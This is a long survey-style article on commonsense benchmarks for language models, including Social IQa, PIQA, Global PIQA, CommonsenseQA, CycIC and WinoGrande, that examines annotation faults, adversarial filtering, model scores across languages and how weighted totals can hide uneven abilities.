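Many poor questions passed the checks. Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025), in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, had two researchers review all 1,954 development questions and judged 576 (29.5%) faulty. Of these, 361 had problems of meaning, such as an answer that attributes an action to the wrong person, puts events in the wrong order, or is no more plausible than another option. Another 130 had implausible or unnatural answers, and 85 had structural faults such as repeated options.

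A majority vote can easily miss such faults, since workers must choose an answer and may agree on the least bad one. Two researchers may also be stricter than most readers. But in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Balepur and colleagues (2024) also disputed some of the gold answers after collecting thousands of new plausibility ratings.

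### What BERT scored in 2019

Sap and colleagues fine-tuned three models and reported each model's best result from a range of training settings. On the test set, BERT-large scored 64.5%, BERT-base 63.1% and GPT 63.0%. Guessing would give 33.3%. New workers scored 84.4% on a sample of 900 test questions. Earlier workers had chosen the gold answers by vote, so the human score measures how often new workers agree with the earlier ones, not the limit of how well anyone could understand the situations.

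BERT-large has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base but scored only 1.4 points higher. More training questions didn't seem to help much either. BERT-large's accuracy began to level off after about 20,000, and Sap and colleagues estimated that it would need nearly a million to pass 80%. That estimate was a poor guide to how other models would do, since another fine-tuned model had reached 83% by 2021.

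### How much the options give away

Besides showing BERT-large only the answers, the researchers tried hiding just the context or just the question. These results are for the development set, where its full score was 66.0%. The last column below corrects each score for guessing. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/3, so

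*k* = (*a* − 1/3) / (2/3)

| What BERT-large could see | Accuracy | *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 45.5% | 18% |
| Context and answers | 52.1% | 28% |
| Question and answers | 52.7% | 29% |
| Everything | 66.0% | 49% |
| People, seeing everything | 86.9% | 80% |

BERT-large scored 32.7 points above chance with the full input and 12.2 points above chance when it saw only the answers. More than a third of its margin above chance therefore didn't require knowing what had happened or what the question was. The dataset had already been through question switching and a style classifier that removed easy questions, so neither had removed all the clues in the answers.

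The calculation of *k* assumes that the model either knows an answer or has no idea, which is probably too simple. BERT-large would also score 45.5% if it could rule out one distractor in 73% of questions and then guess between the remaining two options. That seems plausible, since some distractors would be wrong in almost any situation, such as a woman who has just given birth throwing her baby at the wall. Rejecting these takes some social knowledge, but it takes less understanding of the particular situation than the questions' format suggests.

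Adding only the context to the answers raised BERT-large's accuracy by 6.6 points, and adding only the question raised it by 7.2. Adding both raised it by 20.5, well over the sum of the two gains. The model must have used the context and the question together on at least some items, as Sap and colleagues intended.

### Wrong time, wrong person

Many of BERT-large's wrong answers described something that was true in the story, but at a different time. In one example, Remy gives a concierge her account details to check into a hotel, and the question asks what she will want to do next. The model chose "arrive at a hotel", which she must already have done, over "get the key from Skylar". In other cases it mixed up the characters. When Aubrey unexpectedly loses an arm-wrestling match to Alex, the model predicted that Alex, the winner, would feel ashamed. The answer marked correct is "boastful".

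Sap and colleagues suspected that the model was matching words that often occur together, such as "losing" and "shame", without keeping track of who did what, even though it had trained on more than 33,000 questions, many of which required these distinctions. In their audit, Mousavi and colleagues found wrong timing and wrong participants among the benchmark's own faults, so some of the model's apparent confusion may have come from the questions.

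The results by question type are less clear. Both the paper's text and its chart caption describe motivations as relatively easy and wants and descriptions as hard, but the text describes effects as hard while the caption describes them as easy. Bhargava and Ng repeat the caption's description in their survey. GPT-3 later did worst on questions about what someone needed to do beforehand, which the 2019 text lists among the easier ones for BERT-large. So the order of difficulty seems to depend on the model as well as on the kind of social knowledge.

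Confusing the people involved was a more persistent problem. In 2022, Sap and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored 5 to 15 points higher on questions about the main actor than on questions about others. In one question, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children. Asked what Tracy will want to do next, GPT-3 chose "save up for a vacation", which suits Aubrey. In a 2023 update, GPT-4 was still 7% less accurate on questions about others.

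The researchers suggest that this comes from the training text, which usually follows one protagonist and describes that person's thoughts in more detail. They also suggest that models may have trouble working out who a pronoun refers to. Only 28% of the questions are about other people, so the overall score reflects this weakness less than a balanced test would.

### What a fourteen-word story leaves out

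None of ATOMIC's nine dimensions covers what a person believes. Social IQa has questions about why Alex did something or how Alex feels, but no question type for what Alex mistakenly believes. Psychologists often study mistaken beliefs with a false-belief test, in which an object is moved while someone is out of the room. ToMi, a benchmark of automatically generated stories, uses the same idea. In one story, Nathan leaves the garden and Noah then moves a banana from a basket to a suitcase. Nathan should look for the banana in the basket, because he doesn't know it has moved.

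Social IQa also doesn't test social understanding that develops over time. In *Towards Social AI*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2024) illustrate what social understanding involves with games in which players hide their roles. Over several rounds of discussion, a player may begin to suspect another after noticing who trusts whom and who avoids questions. The player has to interpret tone and gesture as well as words, follow relationships among several people, and revise beliefs about them. A 14-word context usually describes a single moment involving one or two people, and the model never has to revise an earlier inference.

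Tests that ask several questions about the same story come a little closer. Mousavi and colleagues gave models short stories that may contain a faux pas, each with four questions about what was said and what the speaker knew. GPT-4 got 82% of the questions right but all four right for only 39% of the stories. Much of that gap is expected, since a model with 82% accuracy and independent errors would get all four right for about 45% of the stories (0.82⁴). Still, a respectable score on separate questions can hide how rarely a model understands a whole episode.

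Cultural differences are harder to see in the data because the method tends to remove them. The questions are in English and come from ATOMIC's events, and the majority vote discards minority answers. For example, a host whose guest finishes everything on the plate may feel pleased or may worry that there wasn't enough food, depending on local custom. If most workers shared one custom, their answer would become the gold answer, and nothing in the context would show that it depended on custom. Mousavi and colleagues looked for culturally biased assumptions, among other faults, but didn't count them separately, so the size of the problem is unknown.

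Lee and colleagues treat social norms as one kind of shared belief that people need in order to interpret each other. Social IQa has no questions directly about norms. It reflects them only through what the workers expected people to want, feel or do.

### The link to theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, motives and feelings to other people and to use them to predict what they will do. In 2019, Sap and colleagues described the inferences in Social IQa as closely related to it. The 2022 paper calls the abilities that Social IQa and ToMi test "necessary but not sufficient" for theory of mind. On this view, a model with theory of mind should pass both tests, but passing them doesn't prove that a model has it.

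The 2019 claim is reasonable for much of the benchmark. A third of the questions are about motivations or reactions, and so directly about mental states. Another 29% are about wants, although ATOMIC classes these as events because the answers name actions. To answer the arm-wrestling question, a model must also distinguish one person's feelings from another's.

But a reader can answer most of these questions by knowing how people typically behave, for example that winners tend to feel proud and that people tend to clean up their own mess. The reader rarely has to imagine someone who sees the situation differently, which a false-belief test requires. The remaining 38% of questions, on descriptions, needs and effects, involve even less reasoning about other people's minds. Working out that a pet sitter needs a key to the house, for instance, is mostly practical reasoning.

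In the 2023 update, GPT-4 scored 79% on a sample of 400 Social IQa questions but only 59% on ToMi's questions about what characters believe, where guessing gives 50%. Newer models are far more capable, so these figures are a poor guide to AI today, but the gap between them is evidence that the two tests measure different things.

However, GPT-4 may have seen the Social IQa development questions in training, which would inflate the first score. ToMi also has some wrong labels and rejects some answers that are right but less specific than expected. When Mousavi and colleagues corrected both problems, GPT-4's score on their version rose from 70% to 85%. Their version mixed belief questions with easier factual ones and used a different format, so the 15-point gain can't be applied directly to the 59% score.

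The content of the questions and the scores therefore both strongly support the claim that doing well on Social IQa is not sufficient for theory of mind. The claim that it is necessary is more doubtful, because people have theory of mind, and new workers still disagreed with about one in six of the gold answers. A model can also fail because of how researchers determine which answer it chose. One version of GPT-3.5 scored 55% when they compared the probabilities of the answers and 60% when it saw all the options and named one. The 2022 paper's first experiments used only the probability method, with GPT-3, and got 55% at best. That was good evidence that GPT-3 did badly on Social IQa in that format, but much weaker evidence about what it could infer about other people.

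## Physical plausibility in PIQA and Global PIQA

PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge in English. *Global PIQA* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2025) extended its format to more than 100 languages and found that this knowledge is harder to separate from local custom than it might seem. This complicates the expectation that physical questions ought to be easier to mark than social ones. An egg yolk behaves the same way in every country, but whether a guest pleases the host by finishing everything on the plate depends on local custom.

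### A goal, a solution and a trick

One PIQA goal is to separate an egg white from its yolk using a water bottle. In one solution, you squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and then release, so that suction lifts the yolk. In the other, you press the bottle against the yolk and keep pushing. Both solutions mention suction, but only releasing a squeezed bottle creates any. PIQA's goals describe a result and its solutions describe procedures, so the solutions are fairly long, averaging about 21 words.

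Workers looked for ideas on pages from instructables.com, where people post illustrated instructions for anything from cooking to car repair. The pages reminded them of household things they would otherwise rarely think of, such as shower curtains or chalk. The website's projects, such as a backpack made of duct tape, are unusual but use familiar materials. Bisk and colleagues asked for two goals from each page, hoping that one would come from a later stage of the project, where the worker has to say what has already happened.

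Workers wrote a wrong solution, called the trick, under instructions that ruled out obvious mistakes such as cooking with motor oil. They often added a negation, changed a number, or replaced an important object with a related one that wouldn't work. For example, the right way to find something lost on a carpet is to put a hair net over the end of a vacuum cleaner, and the trick is to put a solid seal there instead.

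In about 60% of PIQA's questions, the two solutions differ by only one or two words, which leaves little room for differences in style. Right and wrong solutions also have almost the same distribution of lengths, and at least 85% of their vocabulary overlaps. Small edits can still contain annotation artefacts if workers tend to make the same kinds of change when they write wrong solutions.

Some questions are not strictly about physics. One is about how to keep all the clocks in a house accurate. In one solution, someone stands at a solar clock and shouts out the time while another person adjusts the other clocks. The better solution is to buy digital clocks. Both would work, and the choice depends on convenience.

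### How AFLite decides what to discard

Bisk and colleagues used an automatic filter called AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering). *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for a large set of questions about who or what a pronoun refers to. The filter is based on the assumption that if simple classifiers can predict a question's answer, the question probably contains a giveaway.

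Sakaguchi and colleagues started with about 53,000 questions. They used 6,000 to fine-tune RoBERTa and then discarded those. The fine-tuned model converted each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the question. The filter then worked in rounds:

1. Choose 10,000 questions at random and train a linear classifier to predict their gold answers from the embeddings. A linear classifier only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.
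2. Use this classifier to predict the answers to all the other questions.
3. Repeat the first two steps until there are 64 classifiers, each trained on a different random sample.
4. Give each question a score, which is the share of its predictions that were correct.
5. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, but keep any that scored below 0.75.

In the first round, each question is in the training sample about 14 times out of 64 and gets a prediction the other 50 times. If 45 of those 50 predictions are correct, the question scores 0.9 and the filter may remove it. The rounds continue until fewer than 500 questions score at least 0.75 or the dataset gets too small. WinoGrande kept 12,282 questions, about a quarter of those that entered the filter, which implies about 70 rounds.

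Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, later worked out what this procedure approximates. They define the bias of a dataset *S* as the average accuracy of such classifiers on questions outside their training samples. When the samples are random and of fixed size, this is the same as the average score of the questions:

*R*(*S*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ *s*ᵢ

Here |*S*| is the number of questions and *s*ᵢ is the expected score of question *i*. The ideal filter would compare every large enough subset of the data and keep the one with the lowest *R*, but there are too many subsets to check. AFLite instead removes the questions with the highest scores, then trains new classifiers because the remaining questions may contain different patterns.

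AFLite can find subtle patterns. In one question that it removed from WinoGrande, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was very weak. A model can answer by matching the negative word "weak" to the person described negatively. In a question that AFLite kept, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school. Neither waking time is good or bad, so the model has to work out who had less time.

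Le Bras and colleagues tested whether removing such patterns helps a model on other data. They filtered SNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%, while people still did well. They then tested RoBERTa on sentence pairs designed to fool models that rely on shared sequences of words. It scored 46.3% after training on the filtered data, 28.2% after training on all the data and 19.6% after training on a random sample of the same size as the filtered set, so the filter had removed a real shortcut. But on questions that need world knowledge and common sense, the random sample gave the best result, 56.4% compared with 53.9% for the filtered data.

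AFLite can't distinguish a question whose wording gives away the answer from one that is simply easy. One PIQA question asks how to make an outdoor pillow, and the options are to blow into a tin can or a bin bag. If BERT already represents tin cans as hard, a linear classifier may find the answer easily, and AFLite may then discard a good question about materials. AFLite also filters on the goal and solutions together, so a question that passes may still be answerable from the solutions alone.

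### What the 2019 scores measured

Bisk and colleagues fine-tuned three models on PIQA's 16,000 or so training questions. Guessing would give 50%.

| | Parameters | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 124 million | 70.9% | 69.2% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 67.1% | 66.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 79.2% | 77.1% |
| People, by majority vote | | 94.9% | |

BERT beat GPT on most other benchmarks at the time but scored below it on PIQA, probably because the filter that removed easy questions used BERT's embeddings. BERT's 66.8% is therefore not a fair estimate of its accuracy on physical questions in general, and the filter may account for some of RoBERTa's ten-point lead. The comparison between RoBERTa and GPT is also uncertain, because RoBERTa has almost the same design as BERT and the filter may have removed some questions that were easy for it too.

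The human figure is also probably higher than an ordinary person would score. Bisk and colleagues used only workers who had scored at least 90% on a qualification test, and they counted the majority's answer, which removes many individual mistakes. If three people were each right 86% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 95% of the time. Some of the apparent human errors were correct answers that took a web search to confirm.

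People answered the development questions, so their score is best compared with RoBERTa's 79.2% on the same questions, a gap of about 16 points. The gap looks larger after correcting for guessing. With two options, the formula used for Social IQa becomes *k* = 2*a* − 1, which gives 58% for RoBERTa and 90% for the human majority.

Because so many pairs differ by a single word, Bisk and colleagues could also measure how accuracy varied with that word. RoBERTa got 90% right when the word was "spoon", 75% for "water" and 66% for "freeze". They suggest that water is harder because it has many uses and possible substitutes, while a spoon has few. RoBERTa did little better than guessing on "before", "after", "top" and "bottom". For example, it chose pushing a straw in from the top as the way to remove a strawberry's stem. These words express relations that matter in almost any physical task, so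 the failures are better evidence of a gap in physical understanding than the overall score is. However, they describe only one model from 2019.

### Can a model learn physics from text?

Bisk and colleagues built PIQA partly to argue that learning about the world from language alone is limiting. They thought knowledge "should be learned from interaction with the world" and only then communicated in language. They expected that a model might one day match people on PIQA after heavy fine-tuning on similar material, but wrote that this would miss the point.

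Their position is hard to test because it is partly about how a model ought to learn. But it also suggests that models without physical experience will keep failing simple physical questions.

Some early evidence supported this. *POSQA* (Shu, Han and colleagues, 2023) contains 12,000 questions about which of two things is bigger or smaller. GPT-3 scored 52% on the yes/no questions, where guessing gives 50%, and GPT-3.5 scored 69%. GPT-3.5's score rose to 90% when the researchers put the correct sizes in the prompt, and fell to 38% when they swapped the two sizes. They concluded that an understanding of the world learned from text is easily misled.

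Their results have other explanations, however. GPT-3 scored 69% when the question began with "which" instead of asking for a yes or no, so the format caused much of its difficulty. A model that accepts false sizes may be relying on the prompt, as a person might when asked about unfamiliar objects. The 92 things in the dataset also range from a proton to the universe. People don't learn the size of a proton by handling one, so a poor score on such questions is little evidence that physical experience is needed.

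The prediction has largely failed for newer models, at least on written questions. Scores on PIQA have risen, and the 2026 version of Global PIQA includes 103 new four-option questions, mostly about objects, space and what people can do with things. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has never handled a physical object, answered all 103 correctly in English.

Google trains Gemini on images and video as well as text, so its result doesn't show how much a model can learn from text alone. The result still counts against the idea that a model needs hands-on experience, because seeing objects in images and video is different from interacting with them. By 2022, models trained only on text had also become much better at naming the colours of objects. A written test can't show whether a model could guide a robot through these tasks, which may need knowledge that is hard to put into words.

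### The two splits of Global PIQA

Most multilingual benchmarks are translated from English, so their questions are about life in English-speaking countries, whatever language they are in. For Global PIQA, Chang and colleagues instead recruited language researchers to write questions in their own languages and offered them co-authorship. The 2025 version had 335 contributors from 65 countries and covered 116 language varieties, counting dialects and different scripts separately. The 2026 version covers 141.

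The main part of Global PIQA is the non-parallel split, in which every language has its own 100 questions. Each question has a prompt and two solutions, as in PIQA. At least one native speaker wrote or checked every question. The Finnish contributor wrote about saunas and reindeer, the Dutch one about bicycle maintenance, and the Korean group about military service. Another group read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents to check that the wording sounded natural.

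Most groups wrote their questions by hand. The Tamil group found questions written by language models consistently inadequate, and the Japanese group kept only 66 of the 300 new questions it had ChatGPT write.

More than half of the questions in this split involve something specific to the culture, such as a local food, a tradition or a rule that varies by region. Chang and colleagues chose these questions first when they had more than 100 to pick from. They note that a reader can work out the answers to many of them without knowing the food or tradition involved.

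The parallel split, added in 2026, contains the same questions in 131 language varieties. Two native English speakers wrote 109 questions that avoided local customs. They drew loosely on PIQA and other datasets, and included a few questions from the non-parallel split that leading models had got wrong. Gemini models translated the questions, and native speakers corrected the translations. The Ekpeye translations needed the most correction, an average of 274 characters per question.

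Even some of these questions didn't work in translation. One depended on the difference between melting and dissolving sugar, but at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. Chang and colleagues dropped that question and five others from every language variety. They dropped two more from Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria, because it has no words for north, south, east and west.

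### Near-perfect in most languages, close to guessing in a few

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model in 2025, averaging 91.7% on the non-parallel questions. In the 2026 results, some proprietary models average over 90% on both splits. The best open-weight model that Chang and colleagues tested, Gemma 4 31B, averages 82.4% on the parallel split and 84.9% on the non-parallel split.

The scores behind these averages differ greatly between languages. On the parallel split, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% in English and 32% in Ekpeye, a gap of 68 points. The gap was 71 points for GPT-5.4 and 79 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose lowest score was also in Ekpeye. Guessing among four options gives 25% on average, and a score of 32% on about 100 questions is not clearly better than that.

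Since the questions are the same, Gemini must already have the physical knowledge needed to answer them. It fails in Ekpeye because it doesn't understand the language well enough to use that knowledge, so more experience of the physical world would probably do little to help.

Such failures are rare among the languages tested. The best model for each language scored at least 90% in all but six languages on the parallel split and all but twelve on the non-parallel split.

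Comparing the splits should help separate knowledge of a language from knowledge of the culture, but guessing gives 25% accuracy on one and 50% on the other. The last two columns below correct for this with the same formula as before, using each split's number of options. The accuracies are from the best model for each language and split.

| Language | Culturally specific (non-parallel) | Parallel | Non-parallel | Parallel, corrected | Non-parallel, corrected |
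|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Tunisian Arabic | 100% | 98% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Lingala | 53% | 92% | 72% | 89% | 44% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 91% | 95% | 76% | 93% | 52% |
| Urhobo | 32% | 66% | 89% | 55% | 78% |
| Isoko | 40% | 60% | 96% | 47% | 92% |

Scores drop most from the parallel to the non-parallel split in Lingala and Plateau Malagasy. Chang and colleagues suggest that models have learned these languages better than the cultures of their speakers. After the correction, the drop for Lingala grows from 20 points to 45.

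But cultural content doesn't always make questions hard. All the Tunisian Arabic questions are culturally specific, and the best model got every one right. Only 6% of the Sundanese questions are culturally specific, yet the best model scored 70%. In Isoko and Urhobo, models did better on locally written questions than on translated ones. The non-parallel sets come from different authors and vary a lot in difficulty, as Chang and colleagues warn, so a low score may partly reflect harder or less clear questions.

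Checks on the questions are also uneven. Fifteen people who answered questions in their own languages averaged 95.1%, and none scored below 91%. Most spoke widely used languages, and none was tested in Lingala, Isoko or Ekpeye. Elsewhere, Chang and colleagues found that two contributed datasets had many answers reversed and that 22 Malayalam questions made no sense. They corrected these faults, but a very low score in a language without human results should prompt a check of the questions as well as the model.

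Differences in training text probably explain much of the rest. *MSQA* (2026), which tested models on factual questions written natively in several languages, found that their cultural knowledge followed their likely exposure to relevant text more closely than it followed their general fluency. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 out of 100 in French but 11.3 in Chinese. Chinese text is plentiful, so the amount available in a language can't be the whole explanation. The gap may depend on which texts the developer used, which outsiders can only estimate.

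### Why Global PIQA stopped being purely physical

Chang and colleagues presented the 2025 version as a test of physical common sense, though they defined this loosely. Contributors had to write questions whose answers depended on the physical properties of objects, but the guidelines also encouraged them to draw on religion, literature, folklore and local customs. The 2026 version describes a broader test of common sense that includes social norms, cultural knowledge and basic facts about the world, such as where a famous monument is. Chang and colleagues still removed logic puzzles, programming questions and, where they could, obscure historical facts.

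This change seems to follow from how Global PIQA collected its questions. The organisers wanted native speakers to decide what everyone in their community knows, and people don't sort that knowledge into physical and social. Preparing a festival dish, for example, requires knowing about heat and texture, but also what the dish is supposed to be like. To keep the test strictly physical, the organisers would have had to overrule contributors on questions about cultures the organisers didn't know. Every language also needed at least 100 questions, and removing all the historical ones would have left some languages with too few.

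The original PIQA had the same problem on a smaller scale. Its clock question depends on convenience, and another depends on the health advice to have your ears pierced by a professional. Its narrowness was easier to overlook because the writers and most of its users shared many assumptions about daily life.

A narrow test makes a low score easier to interpret. If a model does badly on questions about whether objects bend, float or fit together, researchers know roughly what it lacks, whereas a score of 72% on the local Lingala questions could reflect weak physical knowledge, unfamiliar customs or trouble with the language. But a test limited to facts that hold everywhere would leave out much of what people in a particular place take for granted, which translated benchmarks already miss.

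The parallel split keeps some of the advantages of a narrow test because Chang and colleagues labelled its questions by type. Of the 109 they originally wrote, 67 concern the properties and interactions of objects, 25 spatial reasoning, 23 the uses of objects, 13 time and 13 counting, with some questions in more than one group. Evaluators can therefore report a separate score for questions about objects. The non-parallel split's label for cultural specificity doesn't allow this, since a question about a local dish can be physical, social or both.

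## General commonsense tests and why they count as different evidence

Global PIQA became a broad test partly because its contributors didn't separate physical knowledge from everything else people around them know. Other researchers aimed for breadth from the start, so they needed a source of questions on many subjects.

### CommonsenseQA and the contents of ConceptNet

Talmor and colleagues built CommonsenseQA from ConceptNet, which holds 32 million statements such as "gambler, CapableOf, lose money". They dropped anything not in English, phrases of more than four words, and vague relations such as RelatedTo. This left 236,208 statements and 22 relations. They then formed groups of three statements that shared a first concept and a relation. One group linked "river" to "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley" by the relation AtLocation.

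A worker who received this group wrote three questions about rivers, one for each answer. The question for "bridge" is where someone can stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet. For each question, the other two places served as distractors, and the worker added one more from ConceptNet and made up another, for a total of five options.

ConceptNet links all three places to rivers in the same way, so knowing that bridges go with rivers doesn't help a model choose between them. The worker had to add a detail that fits only one place, and a reader needs everyday knowledge to see which. The distractors account for much of the difficulty. BERT-large scored 55.9% after fine-tuning, but 92.3% when Talmor and colleagues replaced the hard distractors with random concepts. On 100 of the original questions, the majority answer of five people was right 88.9% of the time.

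Nearly half of the questions (47.3%) came from AtLocation and another 17.3% from Causes. These shares are only a rough guide to what the questions test, because the workers didn't see the relation. "What do audiences clap for?" came from AtLocation, but its answer depends on social convention. Talmor and colleagues therefore took 100 questions and marked the kinds of knowledge that a person would use to answer each one:

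| Kind of knowledge | Questions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| What appears near what | 41 |
| Causes and effects | 23 |
| Parts of things | 23 |
| Purposes | 18 |
| Membership of a larger class | 17 |
| Social conventions | 15 |
| Activities and their settings | 8 |
| Definitions | 6 |
| Preconditions | 3 |

Some questions needed several kinds. The researchers don't mention any target for these proportions, which seem to reflect what ConceptNet contained and what workers found to write about.

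### CycIC: many objects, few kinds of question

Kejriwal and Shen describe CycIC as a test of common sense "in a very broad variety of areas", including time, place, everyday objects and events. A program generated the questions from Cyc, so one template could produce hundreds of them. Davis lists ten templates that he found in the training questions. These are the five largest:

| Template | Questions | Example |
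|---|---|---|
| A bet | 673 | Duke bets Ginger that no machine tool is pasta. Which of them won? |
| A missed call | 639 | April missed a call at 10 a.m. and returned it 11 hours later. When was that? |
| Strange Town | 327 | People may watch films only in the graveyard. Cliff is watching a film. Where is he? |
| Dill Town | 285 | Lily's location depends on which shop Basil is in. Basil is buying coriander. Where is Lily? |
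| A fall | 247 | Misty dropped a blanket off the roof. Would it be damaged? |

The ten templates produced 2,725 questions. Seven of the templates are multiple-choice and account for 2,209 of these questions, about a third of the 6,570 multiple-choice training questions that Kejriwal and Shen counted, assuming both counts come from the same release.

The vocabulary is broad, and other questions mention moon snails, candy thermometers and a Puerto Rican crested toad. But Davis points out that in nearly all the bets the two categories have nothing in common, so the person who proposed the bet wins. A model can therefore get nearly all of them right by always picking the proposer, without knowing anything about machine tools or pasta. The call template has only 288 possible combinations of 24 hours and 12 delays, so many of its 639 questions must be repeats, and one appears eight times word for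 word. Davis thinks the questions mostly show that Cyc has a huge taxonomy and "a random collection of inference techniques".

Davis looked only at the training questions, and the hidden test questions may be more varied. Still, a test can cover thousands of objects while needing only a few kinds of reasoning about them.

### Winograd schemas and WinoGrande

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", readers know at once that "it" is the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" becomes the suitcase. The two sentences have the same structure, so grammar doesn't help, but anyone who knows that a container must be bigger than its contents can answer both. Such a pair is called a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Hector Levesque proposed a challenge based on these schemas in 2011, and researchers commonly use a set of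 273 questions written by experts.

The pairing controls for models that ignore the changed word, because such a model gives the same answer to both sentences and scores exactly 50%. This works only if neither answer can be guessed from word associations. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", from a later collection in the same style, a model can answer correctly by associating lions with predators.

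The trophy sentence requires physical knowledge. Another schema, in which councillors refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, requires social knowledge. Sap and colleagues say the challenge requires both. The case for treating it as a general test is that readers may need almost any kind of knowledge to interpret a pronoun. The format could therefore cover a wide range of knowledge, but the 273 questions cover only what the experts who wrote them chose to include.

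WinoGrande uses the same idea on a much larger scale, with a blank in place of the pronoun. To vary the subjects, Sakaguchi and colleagues had each worker build a pair of sentences around a word from a randomly chosen how-to article. But they also asked for sentences about either two people with contrasting traits or roles, or two objects with contrasting properties or uses. WinoGrande therefore tests mainly social and physical knowledge, across a range of subjects.

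AFLite sometimes removed only one sentence of a pair, leaving the other without the control that made the format attractive. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the remaining questions have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half. It also notes that many of the filtered sentences don't meet the original criteria for a schema.

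### Nine areas from a list of 48

Santos, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Semantic Evaluation of Machine Common Sense*, began with a list of what common sense contains, compiled by Andrew Gordon and Jerry Hobbs. They had collected planning strategies from ten fields, found 988 terms common to all ten, and sorted the terms into 48 areas, eight of which they considered foundational.

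The benchmark covers nine of the 48 areas. Time, space, physical objects, and values and quantities come from the foundational eight. Activities, goals, scheduling and states of the world relate to events. The researchers added the ninth, emotions, to include at least one psychological or social area. They chose the other eight because annotators in an earlier experiment had agreed well when using them as labels. This makes the labels more reliable but doesn't make the nine areas representative of the 48, and areas that are hard to label may also be harder for models.

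Each question belongs to one of four settings: a trip to Europe, bad weather, a camping holiday and a dental cleaning. In the first, Chloe is planning three weeks in Europe with friends after almost two years without a holiday. One question is how she felt after removing destinations in France from the trip. The model must accept or reject each of ten feelings, such as "sad", "excited" and "conflicted", since several can be right.

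The first release has 331 pairs of a question and a possible answer, 173 of them for testing. The best of four models, T0++, had an F1 score of 60.3% on these, compared with 79.9% for people and 35% for random answers. The models tended to answer "no" to almost everything, and F1 gives no credit for correctly rejecting an answer, so T0+, another version of T0++, scored zero.

### What each kind of score can support

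Rashkin and colleagues describe the inference tested in Event2Mind as "limited, but well-scoped". As with PIQA, this narrowness means that a high score supports fewer conclusions but a low one is easier to interpret. Storks and colleagues contrast Event2Mind with the Story Cloze Test, which draws on a wide range of facts about everyday life. *Understanding in Artificial Intelligence* (Maetschke, Martinez Iraola and colleagues, 2021) divides the narrower tests into those of a single process, such as reasoning about time, and those of a whole domain, such as social psychology.

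A general score is meant to support a conclusion about kinds of knowledge that the test didn't include. No test can cover everything people take for granted, but if the questions are a fair sample, a model that does well on them will probably do well on the rest. Even a perfect PIQA score wouldn't justify that conclusion, because questions about physical objects provide no evidence of what a model knows about embarrassment or appointments.

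Because of this difference, Kejriwal and Shen expected a model trained on a narrow benchmark to lose more accuracy on other tests than a model trained on a broad one. Researchers can check this by comparing the models' accuracy across tests.

A general test's score supports a wider conclusion only if its questions are a fair sample. If they aren't, the score accurately measures performance only on those questions.

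### How equal totals can hide different models

A general score is a weighted sum of the scores in each area:

*A* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*a*ₖ

Here *a*ᵢ is the accuracy in area *i* and *w*ᵢ is that area's share of the questions. Suppose a test covers physical, social, temporal and spatial knowledge equally. Model A scores 95% on physical and social questions and 65% on temporal and spatial ones. Model B scores 80% on all four. Both score 80% overall, but someone who wants help with a timetable should prefer model B.

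The test's designers can also change which model comes out ahead, without changing a single answer, by including more questions from some areas:

| Physical / social / temporal / spatial questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 80% | 80% |
| 35% / 35% / 15% / 15% | 86% | 80% |
| 15% / 15% / 20% / 50% | 74% | 80% |

Like WinoGrande, the second row emphasises physical and social knowledge, and like CommonsenseQA, the third emphasises space. Model A scores higher than Model B whenever more than half of the questions come from Model A's two strong areas. Model B's total never changes, because the weights affect a model's total only when its scores differ between areas.

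Real models are uneven. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, used GPT-4o to sort WinoGrande's 1,267 validation questions into five areas, and then compared several open models. Two of them had the same total:

| Model | Total | Physical | Social | Numerical | Spatial | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 66% | 72% | 63% | 62% | 65% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 66% | 74% | 60% | 69% | 78% | 67% |

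Gemma scored higher in four of the five areas, but the totals match, largely because it did worse on social questions, one of the two biggest groups. If all five areas counted equally, Gemma would lead 69.6% to 63.8%. The exact lead is uncertain because the areas can overlap and the smaller ones have few questions. Results also depend on the scoring method; Google had reported 83.7% for the same Gemma model on WinoGrande.

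A very high total leaves less room for hidden weaknesses. In the worst case, all of a model's errors fall in one area, so the accuracy in that area is at least

*a*ᵢ ≥ 1 − (1 − *A*)/*w*ᵢ

If 15% of CommonsenseQA's questions involve social conventions, a model that scores 90% overall could get as few as 33% of those right. A model that scores 98% must get at least 87% of them right. Only about 3% of the questions involve preconditions, so a model could get all of them wrong and still score about 97%.

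### More questions or more areas

A score is also uncertain because the test contains only some of the questions that its designers could have written. For *n* independent questions, the standard error is

SE = √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

With 100 questions in an area and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 72% to 88%. The standard error is 2.2 points at an accuracy of 95% and 4.8 points at 65%. Accuracy over all 400 questions is more precise, with a standard error of about 2 points for either model.

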